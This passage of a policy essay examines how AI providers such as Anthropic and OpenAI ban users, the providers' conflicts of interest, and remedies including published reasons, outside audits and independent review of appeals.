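Most of these precedents depend on other people being able to see what the user did. Friends' comments on the Goebbels quotation helped to show what it meant. Anyone who thinks Facebook has treated them unfairly can also look for similar posts that it left up. Normally only the user and Anthropic can see a conversation with Claude, so bystanders can't confirm an innocent reading, and a banned user can't find out how Anthropic treated others who asked the same thing. Keeping a copy is therefore more important than on a social network, because without one the user can't show even a sympathetic reviewer what happened.

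Because chatbot conversations are private, banning a user also restricts public speech less than removing a social media post, which cuts its author off from an audience. The banned user can still publish anything they like but loses help with reading, writing and work. That loss can be serious, but courts that protect public debate have had little reason to consider how much it matters.

An outside reviewer would also have to handle far more sensitive evidence. YouTube refused to send user data to Appeals Centre Europe, saying the body lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. Much of what people post on YouTube is public, whereas a chat history may contain a medical diagnosis, a client's source code or a confession to an affair, and some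 of it will concern people who never agreed to let anyone read it.

This problem has partial solutions. The user can consent to the disclosure, and the provider can send only the flagged exchanges and enough surrounding conversation to make sense of them. The Oversight Board withheld details of the threatened journalist's case for her safety but still published its reasons. The user's consent doesn't help when the evidence comes from other people's accounts, as when a payment card or shared network links the user to someone the provider has already banned.

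The hardest difference is when the harm happens. A post that incites violence breaks the rule, and may begin to do damage, as soon as it appears, so a reviewer can read it and decide. A question about nerve agents harms nobody until someone acts on the answer, so the provider has to predict what one person will do later, outside its service. Reviewers can't settle that on appeal by rereading the conversation. The Oversight Board came closest to such a prediction in the bullseye case, and it relied on facts about the man's offline conduct that Meta's reviewers might not have had.

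Sharing a prediction is also more dangerous than sharing a published threat. One of the Board's principles is that social media companies should tell each other about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. Another company can read a published threat and form its own view. If AI providers exchanged warnings about private conversations, the recipient would often have only the first company's conclusion. A novelist whom OpenAI had misjudged could then lose access to Claude and Gemini too, even though neither Anthropic nor Google had read the conversation.

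## The case for and against leaving the judgment to the provider

A provider is accountable for a ban if it has to explain the decision to someone who can change it. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, but the public can't reverse those bans. Its Safeguards team can restore an account on appeal, but the same team designs the detection systems. Outside the company, the user's only recourse is usually a lawsuit.

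Anthropic's board is itself subject to some oversight. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, a trust run by "financially disinterested" trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees could in principle replace a board that tolerated careless bans. But their job is to balance the company's profits with its public mission, and Anthropic's terms give banned users no way to appeal to them.

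### The argument for discretion

AI companies defend their discretion with several reasons, which together make an argument like this:

1. Serious misuse can do harm faster than anyone outside the company could rule on it.
2. Only the provider sees the evidence.
3. Exact public rules help people evade them.
4. When a user does harm, the public blames the provider and victims sue it.
5. The provider must therefore be free to act on its own judgment.

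Anthropic says in its consumer terms that in urgent situations, such as "preventing abuse," it may not be able to warn users before it stops offering a service. Acting quickly can matter, since someone who gets a working exploit from a model at noon can use it by one o'clock. But a temporary suspension stops that person as quickly as a permanent ban does, so the provider could suspend the account first, hear from the user, and decide within a few days. Many violations of Anthropic's rules, such as plagiarism, aren't urgent.

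The provider replies that it has too many cases to decide each one twice. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and it would need nearly 4,000 reviewers every day to spend half an hour reconsidering each ban. However, only about 2,200 people a day appealed, and 140 reviewers could spend half an hour on each appeal. A provider can therefore give every appeal a proper second decision and let uncontested bans become final.

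The second premise is only partly true when the dispute is about intent. A provider can compare the user's account with thousands of others, and it can't show the user what those other people typed. But the user may have a document that settles the matter, such as a client's signed permission. Providers can fairly object that a dishonest user could easily forge one. That is a reason to call the client to check, which the provider can't do until it has asked for the document.

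The third premise conflates secrecy about enforcement thresholds with secrecy about which uses are forbidden. If Anthropic announced that it warned customers after 50 flagged requests, a malicious customer would stop at 49. Announcing that it forbids networks of fake news sites would help that customer far less. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, because in October 2026 it added examples to its policy based on misuse it had observed in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

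Still, a precisely worded rule does encourage people to stay just outside it. Britain's rule against "abusive" tax arrangements is deliberately broad because advisers can plan around exact rules. Decisions under a broad rule can still be reviewed, however. The British tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule, the panel publishes anonymised opinions, and the taxpayer can appeal to a tribunal.

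The fourth premise has plenty of support. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and a woman has sued it over her alleged stalker's use of ChatGPT. Providers' terms don't remove this legal risk, though critics might answer that they pass it to users. Pandit and colleagues report that Edwards and colleagues studied 13 providers' terms and found that the terms assigned the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content unconditionally to the user. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, which the victims of a shooting never did, and a teenage attacker couldn't have reimbursed OpenAI for their claims.

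Providers do carry this legal risk, but it supports leaving the judgment to them less than they might like, because a company that fears lawsuits from victims but few from banned users has a reason to ban too readily.

The premises make a good case for leaving a provider "free to act" if that means cutting off a suspect without asking anyone first, but a poor one if it means that nobody can reverse the decision a week later. English police, by comparison, can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion, but they normally have 24 hours to charge or release the suspect, and a court decides whether the suspect is guilty.

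Defenders of discretion can also point to competition. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observed that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. That gives the company a strong reason to treat large customers well, but much less reason to make its bans accurate, because a firm choosing between Claude and ChatGPT can't find out how often each company bans innocent users. Edwards and colleagues doubted that competition would produce fairer terms, and thought it more likely that a few very powerful companies would keep imposing the clauses that suited them best.

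### A judge with something to gain

The main argument against discretion is that nobody should judge their own case. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence. The English judge Edward Coke objected that the College was acting as both judge and party, because it was entitled to half the fines. The College was also keeping a competitor of its own members out of the London market. An AI company has similar interests when it keeps the subscription fee after finding a violation or bans a start-up that is building a rival product.

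One argument for leaving the judgment to the provider is that all businesses decide whether customers have broken their rules. A hotel manager does this with guests, and nobody expects a formal hearing. But if a guest sues, the manager's opinion doesn't settle the matter, whereas an AI provider's opinion may. Few banned users have enough at stake to sue anyway.

An AI provider has a stake in how it judges users' intent, so its own assurance that its decisions are right is weak evidence, though the stake doesn't prove them wrong. Providers have some interests that favor leniency and others that favor strictness, so it isn't obvious which way to correct for them.

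### The revenue from customers in breach

A provider that cuts off paying customers loses the revenue they bring in. Customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), citing the company's share-sale filing. Anthropic repeated the estimate in an amended filing on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for the period as $33.242 billion, so these customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

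The estimate covers what Anthropic earned from customers before it limited or ended their access for what it judged to be breaches of its commercial terms or usage policy. The filing doesn't identify these customers, and much of the money may have come from resellers or companies in unsupported countries, which can breach the terms without any harmful purpose. The estimate leaves out violations that Anthropic hasn't discovered and presumably includes some customers it judged wrongly.

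Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so it keeps earning from a customer under suspicion until it restricts them, and it has no financial reason to hurry the investigation. Some delay is unavoidable, because detection takes time and banned customers come back through new accounts. Anthropic told investors that such delays are common across the industry.

The strength of this incentive depends on how much spare computing power the company has. When demand exceeds the capacity it has booked, Anthropic rents more at a higher price, so dropping a suspect customer can save money or make room for an honest one. But Anthropic arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, largely for computing and infrastructure. If demand slowed, it would have to pay for much of that capacity even if it went unused, and revenue from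 a suspect customer would help cover the bill.

Anthropic's recent conduct doesn't suggest that revenue decides everything. In August and September, it expanded its systems for spotting and restricting violators. It expects violators' share of its revenue to shrink and warned that this could slow its growth. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company materially affects. But a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such a risk, whatever its motives for enforcement. The estimate also doesn't show how long Anthropic had suspected these customers before it acted, which would be much better evidence of whether it had been too lenient.

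### Rivals, critics and free users

Providers have a commercial interest in restricting competitors. Klyman found in 2024 that developers used their policies to keep competitors, and sometimes whole industries, from using their models. Anthropic now states in its usage policy that it doesn't categorically exclude any industry or line of business. But under its October 2025 consumer terms, customers could not use Claude to develop "any products or services that compete with our Services". Claude writes software, drafts documents and does research, so a broad reading of that ban would cover many start-ups.

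Whether an app "competes" can also depend on what its developer intends to do next. Suppose a developer uses Claude to build a note-taking app and considers adding a chatbot. Anthropic benefits if it interprets the developer's intentions broadly. Courts watch for this kind of motive, as the *Enigma* ruling on blocked rivals showed.

Providers have a good reason for the part of the rule that prohibits copying. A competitor that trains its own model on Claude's answers can cheaply copy some of an expensive model's abilities, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But that reason doesn't require the company that profits from the rule to make the final decision about who broke it.

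Critics are also at risk, because Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes could harm its reputation. The clause might cover a journalist who publishes Claude's worst answers, although there is no publicly known case of Anthropic using it this way.

These interests don't cancel out, because they affect different people. If a provider applied the cost threshold described earlier but counted only its own losses, banning a free user would cost it almost nothing, banning a large customer would cost it millions, and banning a rival might be profitable. Three accounts with the same evidence against them could then get different results. Nobody has shown that any provider decides cases this way, but Anthropic doesn't publish its bans by customer size, so outsiders can't rule it out.

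### What each remedy would fix

Providers could adopt any of the following remedies voluntarily, but Pandit and colleagues want authorities and lawmakers to strengthen consumer protection instead of waiting for providers to act.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data export after a ban | Lost work, and missing evidence for an appeal | The mistaken ban itself | Some of the exported material may be dangerous |
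| Published example decisions | Guesswork about what the rules mean | Mistakes about the facts | Hints to evaders; users whom readers might recognise |
| A duty to give reasons | Appeals by users who don't know what they did | A reviewer with a stake in the result | Hints to evaders; staff time |
| Outside audits of sampled bans | Ignorance about error rates and favouritism | The individual user's ban | Outsiders read private conversations |
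| Independent review of appeals | Final decisions by an interested party | Mistakes that nobody appeals | Money, and outsiders reading private conversations |

Data export has the least opposition. EU data protection law already gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and Anthropic lets banned consumers export theirs, with some restrictions. Those restrictions make sense when a user's history contains working malware, but a provider could withhold the flagged answers and release the rest. Export would help a company like Belo less, because its staff relied on integrations that stop working when the account closes.

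Published examples have more supporters. The Santa Clara Principles say companies should give examples of what they permit and prohibit, and the Oversight Board publishes full cases with its reasoning. Anthropic's new examples partly meet this standard, but most illustrate clear violations, such as fake reviews and networks of sham accounts. A penetration tester would learn more from a close case decided in the user's favour, with an explanation of what persuaded the reviewer.

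Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their warning thresholds secret, so they would probably resist publishing examples that revealed how they caught someone. They could describe only the conduct and leave out how they detected it. Privacy is harder to protect, since colleagues might recognise a user from an unusual research project. A provider could blend several cases into one, but readers then couldn't tell whether it had ever decided a case that way.

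A duty to give reasons has the most legal backing. The EU already imposes one on hosting services through the Digital Services Act, and Meta's Oversight Board supports one. OpenAI has declined to explain at least one ban when the user asked. The usual objection is that criminals would learn from the reasons. But American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit, even though some applicants are fraudsters.

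An exception for live investigations answers the strongest version of that objection. Banks in many countries cannot legally tell customers that they have reported them for suspected money laundering, because a warning would let the customers move the money. Google's 2024 terms promised to give reasons except in cases such as an ongoing investigation, which is roughly the kind of promise an AI provider would need.

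A company that decides for itself when an investigation is live could keep every investigation open indefinitely. A time limit would prevent this. For example, the provider might have to give the user an explanation after 90 days unless the police asked for longer. The DSA doesn't require services to explain why they restricted deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. A similar exemption for mass-produced fake accounts would let AI companies concentrate on the people who might have an innocent explanation.

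Outside audits would address the conflicts of interest more directly. The pressure for them comes mainly from the EU. From 2027, OpenAI must be audited at least once a year on how it enforces its terms, though it is not yet settled how far the audits will extend to private chats. OpenAI will also pay the auditors, which gives them some reason to be lenient.

Auditors would need to sample accounts that the provider flagged and left open as well as those it banned, because bans alone would reveal only where it had been too harsh. They could test for favouritism by comparing how the provider treated large and small customers, and competitors and everyone else, when the evidence against them was similar. The time from first flag to restriction would be especially informative for customers who spent a lot.

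Privacy is the most serious objection to such an audit. Under its October 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic could train models on conversations it had flagged for safety review, even if the user had opted out of training. Flagged users therefore had less privacy than many probably assumed. Showing their conversations to another company could still harm them, so auditors would need to work on the provider's premises, with names removed and no right to take copies.

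Of the five, only independent review of appeals makes a provider fully accountable, because the reviewer hears the user's explanation and can change the result. Longpre and his co-authors proposed a similar review for researchers as part of their safe harbour, and the EU's dispute bodies offer social network users a weaker, non-binding version. An AI company could refuse to share user data with such a body on privacy grounds, as YouTube has, and would have better reason to do so.

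A large provider could probably afford outside review of appeals. If a reviewer had charged $100 for each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026, the total would have been about $40 million. That is about a quarter of 1% of Anthropic's revenue for those six months, which was about $16.3 billion. A start-up with thinner margins would find the fees harder to afford, and users might file frivolous appeals if appealing were free.

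A provider could also begin by sending an outside reviewer only the bans where its own judgment deserves the least trust: those that depend on the user's intent and those of competitors. Its own staff could keep handling disputes over an unsupported location or a stolen payment card. The account could stay suspended during the outside review, so the provider could still act at once against someone it believed to be dangerous.
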